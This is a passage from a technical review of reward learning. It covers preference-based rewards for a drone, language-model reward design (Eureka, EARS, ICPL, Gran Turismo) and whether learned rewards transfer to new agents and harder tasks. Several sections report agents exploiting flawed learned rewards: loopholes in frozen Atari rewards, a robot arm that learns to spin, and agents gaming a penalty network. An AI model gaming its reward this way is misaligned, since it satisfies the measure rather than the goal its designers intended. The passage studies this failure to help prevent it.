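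In a separate run, a person made the comparisons. They saw 1,064 pairs of 1.25-second clips and gave a usable answer for 1,000. The run took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. The same person then chose which saved version of the policy to fly.

Merk and colleagues loaded four policies onto a real 220-gram drone without further training: one from the hand-written reward, one from each method with synthetic comparisons, and one from the person's comparisons. All four flew continuous loops, including the standard method's best policy, even though that method's average score in simulation was 55.2%.

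They also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from a person's comparisons alone, without changing any settings, and flew it on the real drone. A reward for following one circle doesn't describe a figure of eight, so an engineer would have had to write a new one. The researchers see this as a way for non-experts to specify new skills, but that remains to be tested, because the annotator in the powerloop run was the engineer who had designed its hand-written reward.

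### Disagreeing with one's own reward

Since the annotator and the designer were the same person, the 1,000 answers show how well an engineer's reward matches the engineer's own judgement:

| | Person chose A | Person chose B | Person called it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward ranks A higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward ranks B higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the two agree on 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Including ties, the reward's TAC is (561 − 363)/√(924 × 1,000) = 0.21. The drone trained on this reward flew its loops, even though the worst of the eleven practitioners' lander rewards had a higher TAC, 0.24, and never produced a landing on the pad.

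Merk and colleagues conclude that hand-written rewards in general are at fault. A person watching a manoeuvre judges it as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a sum of terms that each score a single moment. The annotator knew the task as well as anyone could, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement. The annotator's answers must also have contained a consistent signal, because an agent trained on them learned to loop.

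The engineer's mistakes could explain some of the gap. If the reward matched the engineer's preferences perfectly, 39% of the engineer's answers would have to be wrong, far above the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues observed. But errors are more common on close calls, and the method selects pairs on which its networks disagree. If the engineer was right on 90% of clear pairs and guessed on unclear ones, an agreement of 60.7% would mean that only about 27% of the pairs were clear. That seems too few, because the engineer could have called a tie or declined to answer but did so on only 140 of the 1,064 pairs. Showing the engineer some pairs twice would have measured the noise directly.

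The camera angle is another possible cause. People can see the shape of a flight but not the commands behind it, and Merk and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement depends on the viewpoint. The largest coefficient in the reward is on distance from the loop's plane. If the camera faces the loop, a drone leaving the plane moves towards or away from the camera, which is hard to see in a short clip. On such pairs, the reward would measure a deviation that the annotator missed, even though the annotator was also the engineer who wanted it measured.

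Even a good hand-written reward would probably disagree with viewers about some pairs of short clips, because the engineer wrote it to train a drone that couldn't yet loop. Rewarding speed along a circle can help the drone start its first loop. But a drone diving fast along the circle towards the floor also earns plenty of reward in a 1.25-second clip, even though a viewer can see that it is about to crash.

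The 60.7% is good evidence that the reward and the engineer's visual judgment measured different things, but weak evidence that the engineer's judgment was the better guide, because it comes from one person, one manoeuvre and one run. Independent viewers could test which reward trains the drone to fly better by comparing flights from both policies without knowing which was which. Merk and colleagues show the flights in photographs and a video but report no such ratings.

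### Keeping the hand-written reward for the task

A learned reward can supplement a hand-written one. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of simulated robot hands to pass objects, twist off bottle caps and push blocks. With hand-written rewards, the hands completed most of the tasks, but their fingers twisted around each other or bent into strained poses. Five people therefore compared videos and chose the more human-like movement, with 1,000 comparisons in each round.

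The network sees only the positions of the finger joints and the commands to them, over about a third of a second. It has no information about the bottle or the block, so it can't tell whether the hands have done their job. The agent trains on a sum instead:

r = r_task + α · c · r_learned

Here c is adjusted to track the average size of the task reward during training, so that neither part dominates the other. Ding and colleagues report that after four rounds, the probability that people preferred the tuned hands' movements over the original ones had improved by 22.3%.

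This division of labour makes sense because an engineer can easily specify whether the cap came off, while people can easily see whether a hand looks natural. The network also doesn't have to guide an untrained agent to the goal, because the hands can already do the task when the learned reward is introduced. But the comparisons don't determine α, the coefficient that balances finishing the task against moving naturally, so an engineer still has to set it by hand.

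## Can language models supply the features or the coefficients?

Comparisons can set the coefficients of a linear reward only after someone has chosen the features. El Amrani took his six features from colleagues, and the racing experiments kept nearly all of a reward that engineers had already refined. Language models can propose features from a description of the task. They can also propose coefficients, though the evidence so far suggests they are worse at that.

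### Reward functions as code

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write whole reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the simulator's source code without the reward, and wrote 16 candidate rewards in Python. The system trained an agent on each candidate that ran. A fitness function then scored the agents, for example by checking whether a pair of robot hands had completed the task. GPT-4 received the reward whose agent scored highest, with a record of how each term's value had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search lasted five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so they tried up to 400 rewards per task.

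The record helps because a fitness score doesn't show which term needs changing. If a term's value stays flat throughout training, the agent isn't responding to it, and a different coefficient or formula may help. Without the record, the average score on nine standard robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks. That figure seems to include ties, since they also write that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine standard tasks and 15 of 20 two-handed ones, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The training settings were tuned to the experts' rewards, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka had hundreds of attempts, and its rewards were selected with the same fitness function that scored the final agents. Its first-round rewards were worse than the experts' on average, so the result depends on the search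 as well as on GPT-4's prior knowledge.

Someone still has to read the code. One of the printed examples is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation:

r = 0.5 × (rotation term) + 0.3 × (distance term) − 0.2 × (spin penalty)

The spin penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5 and e^(−5(speed − 0.5)) above it. At a speed of 0.6 it is 0.61, and at a speed of 2 it is 0.0006, so the penalty nearly disappears when the object spins fast. A reader can spot and fix this, but nothing in the search favors fixing it as long as the agent's fitness is good.

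Someone also has to write the fitness function, and for some goals that is as hard as writing the reward. Ma and colleagues replaced the fitness function with a person's written comments while teaching a humanoid to run. Most of the 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait, which was slower but more stable than the one Eureka had found without those comments.

### Later searches

Much of the later work keeps this loop but changes the search method. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists versions that evolve the structure of the reward, search a tree of alternatives, or let a language-model agent inspect the source code. *R²E* (2026) splits exploring new rewards and cautiously refining good ones among three language-model roles, and keeps a shared pool of the best rewards found. It leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop searching. *Progress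 Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes these methods for often needing human feedback or a long search, and breaks each task into short subtasks with simpler rewards.

Other methods separate the features from the coefficients. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) has a language model propose the reward, then adjusts the reward's parameters when the reward and the language model rank the robot's attempts differently. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) has a language model write the terms and tunes their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. Mo reports better agents and fewer evaluations on the two sets of tasks Ma and colleagues used.

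Mo tunes each term separately, against a measure of the behaviour that term targets, such as speed or stability. This can find a good threshold for a stability penalty, but it can't determine how much speed a gain in stability is worth. That depends on the terms' relative coefficients, which have to be judged by the agent's overall behaviour.

### Racing without a fitness function

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* removes the fitness function. GPT-4o received a one-sentence goal, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship," and a commented list of the game's variables, but no simulator code. In each of four rounds, it wrote ten reward functions, each a weighted sum, and chose their coefficients. A filter kept the five with the highest TAC, measured against judgements from earlier rounds, and an agent trained on each.

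GPT-4.1 then compared the five agents in pairs, using video and recorded driving data. A Bradley–Terry model ranked the agents from the ten comparisons. One of the researchers wrote comments on the top agent, and GPT-4o used them to revise that agent's reward function.

The researchers compared the results with GT Sophy, an agent trained on the current version of the reward that engineers had developed for superhuman racing. They ran each of three versions of the search ten times, then trained agents on the final rewards for five times as long as during the search. They counted an agent as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

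| Search | Agents within the limits | Better average finish than GT Sophy | Best agent's distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rewards trained per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward trained per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Five rewards trained per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy finished 318 m behind the leader. The full method can therefore beat the experts' reward, but it did so in only three of ten searches. Without a person's comments, most searches ended with an agent that broke the limits. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are no longer current, so these success rates may understate what the method can do now.

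GPT-4.1's comparisons were nearly as good as people's. Ten people who knew the game agreed with each other on 79% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 74%. When GPT-4.1 had only the video, as the people did, its agreement fell to 63%. The TAC filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 judgements to predict the winners of comparisons clearly better than chance, and each search collected at most 40.

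The search saves an engineer's time but uses a lot of computing. Its 20 short training runs take as much computing as four full-length ones. A full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, so one search needs about 40 days of that equipment. The runs can go in parallel.

### When new coefficients were enough

GPT-4o chose its features consistently. All 200 rewards the researchers analysed had terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, and 91% had one for smooth driving. The engineers' reward has similar terms. When the researchers retuned the coefficients of the generated rewards to imitate the best one, the average correlation with it rose to nearly 1. Most of the rewards therefore already had the necessary features and differed largely in their coefficients.

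The researchers then tested whether better coefficients would also produce better agents. They took the final rewards from two poor searches, kept the features, and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent until each reward correlated as closely as possible with the best search's reward on recorded races. They then matched the overall scale and trained three new agents on each reward.

Both retuned rewards correlated almost perfectly with the best one. Retuning the first improved the agents' driving. Agents trained on the second finished higher than before but had more collisions, and they didn't match agents trained on the best reward.

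A reward can correlate almost perfectly with the correct one despite an error in a term that rarely applies. Suppose the reward for progress varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and a collision subtracts 5 but happens on one step in a thousand, independently of progress. A reward with no collision penalty would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the correct one. The researchers don't establish that such an error caused the extra collisions, but it would explain how a reward with such a high correlation could still train a rougher driver.

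Retuning also required a reward already known to be good, so it is a way to test features, not to design rewards. Without such a reward, the coefficients have to come from another source, such as comparisons.

### Comparing trajectories that never happened

EARS (Hatgis-Kessell et al.) takes features from a language model and fits their coefficients to comparisons. It is meant for tasks where trying out policies is slow or dangerous, so it never runs the environment while designing the reward.

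In the first stage, two copies of Gemini 3 play a stakeholder and a facilitator in a structured conversation. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that can't be measured from the available observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over an episode.

In the second stage, EARS makes up trajectories by drawing each feature's total at random from its range. Suppose a pandemic policy runs for 192 steps, and one feature is the share of the population that is critically ill. If that share can be anywhere from 0 to 1 at each step, its total can be anywhere from 0 to 192. A made-up trajectory with a total of 96 has half the population critically ill on average, which is unrealistic.

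Unrealistic trajectories can still be useful for fitting coefficients. In the warehouse example, every step used the same energy, so real trajectories couldn't separate the time coefficient from the energy coefficient. EARS avoids this problem because it varies total time and total energy independently in its imagined trajectories.

But random pairs can also waste questions. In the pandemic task's true reward, having 1% of the population critically ill lowers the reward as much as the strictest lockdown does. The critical-illness totals of two random trajectories, which range from 0 to 192, differ by enough to outweigh the strictest lockdown about 98% of the time, so the answer is the same whatever the lockdowns were. EARS avoids this by asking about pairs whose answers are still uncertain. It fits the coefficients with either the Bradley–Terry model or the linear program.

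Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic rules, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and self-driving cars in highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. In one test, Gemini 3 answered the comparisons after reading a detailed description of the true reward. For the baseline, Gemini 3 used the same description to write a reward directly. The table gives the average TAC against the true reward over three runs:

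| True reward | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for tightening rules while infections are low | −0.14 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Glucose, based on health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Glucose, based on treatment cost | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, based on speed, safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, based on average speed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

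EARS helped most where the directly written reward was poor. When the goal was average speed, there was nothing to trade off, and writing the reward directly worked perfectly. The first pandemic reward is hard partly because one term dominates it. Tightening the rules once when nobody is infected carries the same penalty as 100 steps of full lockdown, so a small error in that term can change the ranking of many trajectories.

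A language model given the true reward's code wrote the detailed descriptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried vaguer descriptions, like those a careful person might write. With these, EARS still scored 0.85 on the health-risk reward, against 0.27 for the directly written reward. On the first traffic reward, EARS scored −0.03 and the directly written reward scored 0.27.

That traffic reward might mislead anyone answering from a description, because it gives 0 for a collision but can give less than 0 for bad driving. For example, a step with a speed score of 0.5 and an average acceleration of 0.8 earns 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, even if every car keeps a safe distance. In the vague description, safety is "the absolute baseline", so a language model that follows it would be unlikely to prefer a crash to a jerky ride. The directly written rewards also scored poorly here, so the problem may lie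 more with the true reward than with EARS.

### Against neural networks and real trajectories

Given 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward with random errors, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the glucose rewards. Much of this performance came from Gemini's features. When EARS used the environment's raw observations instead, the four scores fell to −0.42, −0.05, 0.44 and 0.07.

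Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted two neural networks to comparisons of real trajectories. EARS needed far fewer answers than the first network, but that network was a weak baseline because its input was every measurement from every step, joined into one list. In the glucose task, with 96 observations at each of 5,760 steps, it would have about 550,000 inputs and only a few hundred recorded trajectories to fit them with. EARS matched or beat the second network, which can rank whole trajectories but can't assign rewards to individual steps.

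EARS had another advantage in these tests. The true reward can't score imagined trajectories directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute to its ranking of 500 real ones and used the substitute to answer the comparisons. They then calculated TAC on the same 500 trajectories, so the answers carried information from the test set. This makes the savings over the neural networks hard to judge. Gemini didn't have this information when it answered from a description.

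The EARS experiments used no human-labelled comparisons, and nobody trained an agent on the finished rewards. The high TACs are encouraging, but one lander reward with a TAC of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, and an insulin reward can rank every patient death last and still penalise death too little.

### Letting people pick the best video

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) keeps people as the judges but needs very few comparisons from them. A language model writes six reward functions, an agent trains on each, and a person watches six videos and picks the best and the worst. The language model then revises the rewards using those two choices and the training records. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so each round takes nine and five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners at the end adds four, for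 a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues measured the saving with GPT-4 as the language model and synthetic choices based on each task's score. They compared ICPL with three methods that fit neural reward models to up to 15,000 comparisons, and put the saving at 30 times or more. Two of the nine tasks were so easy that every method got full marks. On the other seven, ICPL's 49 comparisons beat all three methods even at 15,000. The table shows four of them, with higher scores better:

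| Task | Best neural reward model, 15,000 comparisons | 30 GPT-4 rewards, no feedback | ICPL, 49 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged running | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 |
| Humanoid running | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Turning an object, Shadow hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Turning an object, Allegro hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

GPT-4's rewards beat the neural ones on all four tasks before receiving any feedback. Most of the saving therefore comes from GPT-4's existing ability to write rewards, and a smaller part from the choices. The scoring also favours ICPL, because each number is the best of five repeats, and each ICPL repeat is the best of 30 rewards, while a neural method fits one reward model per repeat. Yu and colleagues report that ICPL also leads on average scores.

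When five volunteers made the choices on five tasks, the scores were about 18% better on average than with no feedback, compared with 27% for synthetic choices. Much of the 18% comes from a quadcopter task on which the difference in scores was small relative to the variation between runs. On the other four tasks, the average gain was about 9%. Some of that may come from the language model, because the volunteers worked with the newer GPT-4o, while the no-feedback scores came from GPT-4. Yu and colleagues left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers can't tell from a video whether it obeyed.

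People's judgement helped more when nobody could write a score. In a task to make a humanoid jump like a person, many rewards led it to lift one leg and push off with the other. A fitness function based on height would have accepted this because the robot leaves the ground. But in the first round, the volunteer picked a robot that tried to jump with both legs and never left the floor. Later versions bent both legs and jumped. In an earlier version of the paper, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) report that 17 of 20 other volunteers preferred the result to the best jump from rewards written without feedback.

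The process is slow despite the small number of questions. Every round trains six new agents, and the volunteers had to wait several hours between rounds. By contrast, the 900 comparisons used to teach Hopper to backflip took less than an hour of people's time.

### Who still does what

All four methods relieve people of choosing the features, but they differ in what they leave for people to do:

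| Method | Source of the coefficients | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Language model, revised after training runs | A fitness function |
| Gran Turismo search | Language model, revised after training runs | A goal in words and comments on the best agent |
| EARS | Fitted to comparisons | Answers, or a description from which a language model can answer |
| ICPL | Language model, revised after training runs | The best and worst video in each round |

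Of the four, only EARS designs rewards without training runs. ICPL is the only one shown to improve a language model's reward using a few dozen choices by real people. None of the four fits the coefficients of features supplied by a language model to people's comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose to study this next, but they don't yet know whether people can sensibly compare two epidemics that could never happen.

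## Does a learned reward carry over to new agents and harder tasks?

El Amrani's learned coefficients trained a new agent that finished every bridge, and coefficients fitted to 19 racing cars trained agents for 552. Results like these suggest that a learned reward can be useful beyond the experiment that produced it. There are four ways to check this, and they are easy to confuse:

- train a new agent from scratch on the finished reward, in the same environment
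- train an agent on a larger or harder version of the task
- train an agent after the dynamics have changed, for example with less friction or a different motor
- move a trained policy from a simulator to a real machine

Moving a policy to a real machine doesn't test the reward, because the machine only runs the policy. Merk and colleagues' drone flew real loops, which showed that the simulator was close enough to reality. The reward would matter again only if the drone kept learning in the air. The bridges with gaps of 6 and 7 don't test the reward on harder tasks either, since El Amrani's comparisons already covered those gaps.

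### New agents on a finished reward

In the usual training loop, the agent and the reward model improve together. By the last round, the reward model only has to guide an agent that is already good. Engineers who need one working policy can keep that agent and discard the reward model. They need a reward model that works for agents it wasn't trained with if they want to try a stronger algorithm, use a different kind of network or retrain from scratch.

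McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether learned rewards carry over to new agents. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty on large motor commands. Each reward network learned from 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The researchers varied the agent's total training during those rounds from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they fitted ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new agents on each with the same algorithm. They then scored the new agents on the true reward.

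Longer training improved the original agents but made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps, the agent trains for 160,000 steps between rounds, so it soon runs well, and most of the clips show good running. With 1 million steps, the clips range more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a network fitted mostly to good running gives poor guidance to an agent that can't run yet. Adding clips of agents early in training to the 8-million-step data would test this explanation.

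In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiments, agents never learned to score when the comparisons were collected only at the start of training. A new agent progresses from beginner to expert, so the comparisons probably need to cover every stage.

HalfCheetah's true reward is nearly linear in the robot's measurements, so a complicated goal can't explain the failure. A linear reward on speed and motor effort might have avoided it, because a coefficient fitted to fast running also applies to slow running. El Amrani's single run is consistent with this, since the new agent still learned from scratch even though the fit used only the latest 100 comparisons.

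The second experiment used a 20×20 grid in which a wall with a narrow gap separates an inside room from an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. McKinney and colleagues fitted rewards to 2,500 synthetic comparisons in 20 runs, once with a single network and once with the average of five. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, scoring close to zero. With five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about the same either way, so one could not detect this difference from their scores.

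The trouble came from the outside room, which few clips showed because the original agents spent most of their time inside. A network can give an unfamiliar cell almost any reward, and if that reward is higher than the rewards inside, the best policy is to go to that cell and stay there. The researchers computed the new agents' policies directly from the learned reward instead of training them by trial and error, so the new agents could find such a cell wherever it was.

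Averaging helps because different networks tend to make different errors. Suppose the agent never visited 200 of the cells, each network's errors there are random, and an error of two standard deviations is enough to exceed the best real reward. A single network has a 99% chance of making such an error in at least one of these cells. The average of five independent networks has a standard deviation √5 times smaller, which cuts the chance to about 1 in 1,300. Real ensembles do less well because networks trained on similar data share some of their errors.

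Longer training did no harm in a simpler 10×10 grid, where the new agents did slightly better than the originals. The learned rewards' EPIC distance from the true reward grew after 400,000 steps, but the new agents got no worse. So neither the original agent's score nor EPIC can replace training a new agent as a test of a learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen Atari rewards failed in a similar way, with new agents finding loopholes in three games. McKinney and colleagues note that the cause may be different, however.

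### Why accurate rankings don't prevent this

A reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still train a bad agent. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 shows the warehouse robot shuttling back and forth in front of the bay, and the learned reward wrongly ranks shuttling above everything else. Only 0.2% of random pairs include a shuttling trajectory, so the reward can be 99.8% accurate. A new agent trained on it will still learn to shuttle if it finds that behaviour, because training favours the behaviour with the highest predicted return, however rare it was in the data.

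Tien and colleagues found that a learned reward correctly ranked a robot arm that only folded up below one that reached the target, but ranked an arm that had learned to spin above both. The 52,326 training comparisons were less varied than they might seem, since 324 trajectories are enough to make that many pairs. More pairs from the same trajectories wouldn't have added examples of fast spinning.

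Penalising the agent for behaving unlike the training data made performance even worse when Tien and colleagues tried it as a remedy. They trained a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the data and added its output as a penalty, but the agents learned to exploit the penalty as well as the reward.

### When the same action leads somewhere else

A reward that works perfectly for every agent in the original environment can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose an agent starts in state S, where going left leads to X and going right leads to Y. Leaving X gives a reward of 1, leaving Y gives 0, and either move ends the episode. With no discounting, the best choice is to go left.

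A learned reward has two extra terms: −5 for choosing right and +5 for leaving Y. They cancel for an agent that goes through Y, so the learned reward gives both routes their true returns. Now swap the destinations, so that left leads to Y and right leads to X:

| | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, left | 1 | 1 |
| Before the swap, right | 0 | −5 + 5 = 0 |
| After the swap, left | 0 | 5 |
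| After the swap, right | 1 | −5 + 1 = −4 |

After the swap, right is the better choice, but the learned reward still favours left. Comparisons between complete routes in the original environment can't reveal this problem, because the two rewards agree on every route there.

Errors like this can occur even without an unlucky fit. If people judge single steps by regret and the engineer fits a reward to their answers as if they had judged by summed reward, the fitted reward is −1 for choosing "right" and 0 for everything else. This reward is correct before the swap, when choosing "right" lowers the total reward by 1, but wrong afterwards.

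The −5 causes the problem because it depends on the agent's action. If the reward instead subtracted 5 for arriving in Y, the two terms would still cancel after the swap, and the learned reward would favour right. Features that describe results, such as "the structure collapsed", are therefore more likely to carry over when the dynamics change than features that describe actions.

### What theory rules out

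Most theory on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Skalse and Abate proved that demonstrations from a single environment can't guarantee a reward that works under different dynamics. Their result covers the three standard models of how a demonstrator behaves. If the dynamics change at all, even in only one state, two rewards can fit the demonstrations equally well and still be as far apart in the new environment as the researchers' distance measure allows.

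They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot steers right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time. The other directions work the same way. Here are two rewards that depend on how the robot actually moves:

| Move | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
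| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, steering right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Steering left earns −1, and steering up or down earns 0, so a demonstrator would behave the same way under A and B. Once the floor is dry and the robot always moves straight, it goes right under A and left under B.

Comparisons can distinguish these two rewards. Someone who sees a straight move and a diagonal move to the right should find them equally good under A but prefer the diagonal one under B. Skalse and colleagues showed that comparisons of segments can determine the reward of every move except those that never happen in the environment. A reward learned on the slippery grid can therefore carry over to a dry one. A reward learned on the dry grid is not guaranteed to carry over to a slippery one, because nobody has compared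 diagonal moves. In the earlier example, both of the agent's first moves after the swap were impossible before it.

A change in the discount factor can cause a similar failure. Suppose the learned reward subtracts 90 for entering Y and adds 100 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 the two cancel, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. At γ = 0.99 they add up to 9, so the agent goes to Y instead of collecting its reward at X. Skalse and Abate proved that if a method can't detect potential-based terms like these, it can't guarantee a reward that works at a different discount factor, however close. The result applies to comparisons between complete trajectories, which can't detect such terms.

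These theorems show that a bad reward can fit the data, but not that a fitting procedure is likely to produce one. A procedure that penalises large coefficients is unlikely to produce −90 and +100. A linear reward with six features can't give each move its own value, which rules out many of the worst cases, but the fit can still assign one feature's value to another if the two always change together in the training environment.

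### Learning in more than one environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove two more encouraging results, also for rewards learned from demonstrations. A reward learned from demonstrations in one environment leads to near-optimal behaviour under small changes to the dynamics, and one learned from demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments does so under any dynamics.

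The first result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, who found no change small enough to be safe, because the two papers make different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the reward and let it depend only on the state and action, which rules out the kind of difference between A and B.

The size limit matters even in the example with X and Y. Suppose the learned reward adds k for choosing right and subtracts k for leaving Y, and the two actions swap destinations with a small probability p. Left is truly better as long as p is below ½, but the learned reward favours right once p exceeds 1/(2(k + 1)). That threshold is about 8% when k = 5 and 0.5% when k = 100. Without a limit on k, even a tiny chance of a swap can make the learned reward favour the wrong action.

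Demonstrations from a second environment help because they rule out rewards that fit only the first. A demonstrator switches from left to right after the swap, and a reward function that gives −5 for choosing right and +5 for leaving Y cannot explain both choices.

Earlier work used a yes-or-no test of whether two environments differ enough for a learned reward to carry over, and it assumed perfect knowledge of the demonstrator's policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example where two environments pass this test but the learned reward is the exact opposite of the true one. The demonstrator's actions in both environments have little or no effect on what happens next, so its behaviour reveals almost nothing about its goal, and the reversed reward fits nearly as well. In a third environment where actions matter, an agent trained on that reward tends to leave the state it should stay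 in. They replace the test with a graded measure of how different the two environments are.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learning program choose where to ask for the next demonstration. It picks the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The researchers generated sets of ten small environments with 20 states and five actions each, and collected 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. They then tested the results under 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives the largest loss compared with the best policy, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs, so lower is better. In one kind of set the ten environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, and in the other some pairs were much more alike than others:

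| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Expert's behaviour copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in all ten, taken in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in environments chosen by the program | 2.9 | 12.6 |

Here, a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions, even though better transfer is a common argument for learning a reward. Using several environments made a large difference. Choosing them carefully mattered mainly when the differences between them were uneven.

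When a program chose which of 100 mazes an expert would demonstrate in, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 did when the mazes were taken in turn. The program often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that no reachable cell was worth more than another. An environment can be useful for learning a reward even if nobody can complete the task in it.

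The simulated expert followed exactly the behaviour model that the method assumed, with a known error rate, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. People's demonstrations would be messier. Villin and colleagues also show that some of the loss can remain however many demonstrations they collect, because more demonstrations can't reveal a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

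None of these guarantees covers comparisons, but the reasoning behind them suggests collecting comparisons in several environments too. For example, comparing a few journeys by warehouse robots with different motors would separate the time penalty from the energy penalty.

Engineers can also make the reward depend only on the state, which rules out a term like −5 for choosing right. In the swap example, such a reward can favour left only by valuing X above Y, so it correctly favours right after the swap. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which they say a state-only reward learned from demonstrations works under any dynamics. They argue that large environments with random transitions almost always meet this condition, and they blame poor transfer in practice on unstable training.

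Robots don't move at random between states, though. The condition also fails if the environment has two separate states that the agent never leaves, such as "delivered" and "crashed". A state-only reward can't penalise an action directly, so it can't include terms such as those for motor torque in the running humanoid's reward.

### From easier problems to harder ones

A learned reward can also fail when the dynamics stay the same but the task gets bigger. Suppose people think a delivery is worth 100 steps of the robot's time, but every comparison comes from a warehouse where no route is longer than 12 steps. Their answers show only that a delivery is worth more than 12 steps, so the fitted value might be 15. In that warehouse, the reward would rank every pair correctly and train new agents to deliver. But in a larger warehouse with a 25-step route, delivering returns 15 − 25 = −10 and giving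 up after 5 steps returns −5, so the robot gives up.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether reward models for language models carry over to harder problems. They used competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. They trained the reward models on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems from levels 4 and 5. The reward models learned from labels that marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, not from comparisons. People labelled one of the two training data sets, and a program labelled the other.

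The reward models worked well for choosing among solutions that a language model had already written. Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, added up the reward model's scores for each final answer, and picked the answer with the highest total. This beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on the hard problems.

The result was similar in programming, where the reward model learned only from introductory problems. When the reward model picked the best of 16 programs, the larger language model's success rate on harder, interview-level problems was 10.7%, compared with 6.0% for a single attempt. On competition problems, the language model solved 3 out of 100 instead of 1.

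Training on the reward helped much less. The table shows the share of mathematics problems that the smaller language model solved, using reward models trained on the human labels:

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| On easy problems, rewarded for correct final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| On all problems, with the reward model scoring solutions | 45.4% | 14.9% |

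These percentages imply that the test contained 262 hard problems, so the reward model raised the number solved from 37 to 39. With the program's labels, the number rose from 40 to 42. Under a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems lowered the number solved from 42 to 28. Sun and colleagues emphasise that their best reinforcement-learning model solved 34.0% of all the problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier one trained on every level. The difference is five problems out of 500.

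The difference between choosing solutions with a reward model and training on its scores is consistent with the failures of the robot arm and the grid. When a reward model picks from existing solutions, an error matters only if one of those solutions triggers it. During training, the language model can shift towards solutions that the reward model overrates. But the small gains may also reflect the limits of the language model, which was far weaker than current models and couldn't learn from correct solutions to hard problems if it almost never found one.

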